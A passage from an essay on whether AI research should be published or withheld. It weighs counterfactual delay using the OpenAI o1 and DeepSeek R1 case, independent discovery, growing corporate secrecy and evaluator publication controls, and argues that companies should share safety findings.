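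An adversary may also infer from secrecy that a result is valuable, as Soviet physicists did during the Second World War. This danger is greatest when a field normally publishes everything and a single paper or author disappears, and smaller when companies already keep most of their work private.

Keeping a result secret is also difficult. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws on consultations with 20 experts about how AI companies could protect their methods. It finds no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Many important methods are simple enough to explain in a casual conversation. Protecting them from the most capable governments would probably require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A university that withholds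 a paper will take none of these measures, so the result could leak to a capable attacker while most defenders still know nothing about it.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

All these calculations depend on how long others would take to find a withheld result. The clearest recent evidence is o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. According to Buck, the project existed under the name Q* by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. So OpenAI kept a major advance to itself for about 10 months, despite press reports about Q*, and no rival released anything similar in that time.

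Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to do this. The story is second-hand, but it fits the timing. If it is true, OpenAI misjudged its rivals much as Joliot and Fermi did in 1939, and the release of o1 helped competitors more than the company expected.

DeepSeek caught up quickly after the release. Its November 2024 preview of R1 performed comparably to the preview version of o1, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, and the full model followed in January 2025. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that o1 hid its reasoning steps from users.

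It is therefore not obvious what rivals learned from the release. According to one researcher, rivals had been unsure whether the idea was worth pursuing, and now they could use the model. In Bostrom's terms, this was mainly an idea hazard, because OpenAI kept the details secret but showed that the approach worked.

The method turned out to be fairly simple. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they gave a language model problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward, mostly for being correct, and training made the better answers more likely. The size of the adjustment depended on how an answer compared with the others in its group:

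$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each correct answer then has an *A* of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger push on a hard problem than on an easy one, because fewer of the other answers are right. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

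This training alone raised the score of an early version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American mathematics competition. R1-Zero learned to write longer answers and check its own work because doing so earned more reward, although Guo and colleagues never showed it how to reason.

These dates suggest very different values for the counterfactual delay, depending on what OpenAI might have withheld. Keeping the whole model secret delayed rivals by at least 10 months. Once the model was public, keeping the method secret delayed DeepSeek by at most two to four months, since DeepSeek would have needed some of that time even with full instructions. For the flagged paper in the first row of the table, the expected benefit is $320,000 with a 2-month delay, which favours publishing, and $1.6 million with a 10-month delay, which favours withholding.

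We cannot tell from this case when DeepSeek would have built R1 if OpenAI had never released o1. DeepSeek researchers had already published the formula for comparing answers in early 2024, so they may have been close. The 10 months of secrecy also left outside safety researchers less time to prepare for reasoning models, which soon became the main kind.

Publishing the R1 method helped many more groups. Within months, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed many attempts to reproduce it, comparing their training data, learning algorithms and reward designs. DeepSeek had also released the model's weights and several smaller models trained on its outputs. Without the published method and these models, universities and small companies might have taken much longer than DeepSeek did to catch up with OpenAI. Keeping a method secret can therefore delay a few strong competitors briefly and everybody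 else for much longer.

### How often others find the same thing

Several people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. Their list is little help in estimating how long a typical author could delay a discovery by staying silent, because they looked for discoveries with more than one author, and some of the pairs were years apart.

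Buck reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between model size and training text when DeepMind published it in 2022. If that is right, keeping the rule private did not stop DeepMind from finding it. The secrecy mainly affected outsiders, who went on using the older, less efficient rule. Anyone who read only published papers would have thought that DeepMind found it first.

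Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that it can take weeks to years for another party to discover a method. One factor is whether outsiders can see the method at work. The researchers cite reasoning models as an idea that is easy to notice and copy, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. An author could judge fairly well in advance how visible a method will be, which makes the counterfactual delay easier to forecast than most of what the rule requires.

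A less direct estimate comes from Buck, who guesses that joining a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But the guess is for a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip, so it doesn't measure how long a rival would need to rediscover a secret.

In Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, AI researcher Longpre estimates that the best freely downloadable models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. Sometimes the gap looks even shorter. According to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, the Chinese company Z.ai released a similar model within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Nobody trains a large model in a week, so Z.ai must have been working on it already.

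These gaps are an unreliable guide to how long methods stay secret. A company can catch up in performance by training on a rival's outputs, without discovering how the rival's model works, or by using different methods.

The delay from withholding a result depends on how many other groups withhold it too. Suppose that 10 groups are working towards the same result, and that each has a constant chance per month of finding it and would take 30 months on average. The first group will find it after an average of 30/10, or 3 months. If 8 of the 10 agree to withhold the result, it becomes public only when one of the other two finds it, which takes 15 months on average. With the original numbers, the expected benefit of withholding a flagged paper then rises from $480,000 to $2.4 million, from just below the cost to well above it.

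This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers choose the policy they would want the whole field to adopt. A researcher acting alone may be right to publish a paper that should be withheld if the field had a reliable agreement to withhold such work. But the agreement has to include most of the groups that could find the result, and many of those are now companies that publish little.

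### What companies already withhold

AI companies became more secretive as their research became more valuable. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Fox Business reported that Google and OpenAI planned to share less of their research (*Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*). Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019.

In 2025, researchers told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked some papers completely, besides the embargoes of up to six months. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

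A company that keeps its best training methods secret may slow its rivals and so accidentally delay dangerous capabilities. But commercial secrecy can also keep studies of a model's weaknesses from being published. These studies are often useful for safety, and somebody who wanted to reduce risk would usually want them published, at least after the developer had time to fix the problem.

Start-ups publish even less. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (“More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper”), the journalist 许 (2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team. They examined all 317 private AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion, and counted papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. More than half had none. The 317 companies together produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025.

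OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations in the study, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, which many companies prefer to journals, so it understates how much they disclose. It also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups.

One researcher quoted in the article explains that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Another notes that Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody paid Google for using it.

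By late 2026 the secrecy covered models and test results as well as methods. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, because they feared losing trade secrets. Both had recently promised to let these evaluators work freely. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic said it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

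If the companies never release the models that worried the employees in Mills's report, outsiders may know little about the most capable systems, and no rule about publishing papers would apply to those systems.

### What a norm for public papers can still change

Screening public papers achieves less if companies keep many of their important results private. Suppose companies now withhold 6 of the 10 important results at the imaginary conference. The same screen catches about 3 of the remaining 4 and still flags about 500 harmless papers. Only 0.64% of the flagged papers matter, so the expected benefit per flagged paper is $380,000. That is less than the $500,000 cost, so the screen is no longer worth using, even though its recall and false-alarm rate have not changed.

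Delaying a paper may also become less useful. If a leading company already uses a method in secret, withholding an academic paper about it cannot delay that company. It could only delay groups further behind, including criminals and smaller developers. A publication norm could therefore still reduce misuse somewhat, because misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. If one of the leading companies is likely to build the first AI system that nobody can control, the norm would do much less to delay that system.

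There are exceptions, because companies near the frontier still publish some important methods. The R1 paper is probably the best recent example of a public paper spreading a major capability gain. A norm that universities followed but DeepSeek ignored would not have affected its publication. Academic work can also give the leading companies something they lack. For example, AI companies adopted FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention that university researchers published in 2022.

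Other rules could apply inside companies. California's law SB-53, as Buck describes it, requires AI companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these reports before the public knew it existed, though the reports would not reveal every new training method.

Buck expects the leading company to become more secretive if AI starts to speed up its research, because it would feel less pressure to release its models. A month's delay would then mean missing much more progress than it does now. If outside researchers were two months behind, much of their work might no longer matter.

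I think publication norms could now do more good by getting companies to share safety findings than by getting academics to withhold capability research. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret, but they have much less reason to publish the weaknesses they find in their own models or to explain how they train those models to behave.
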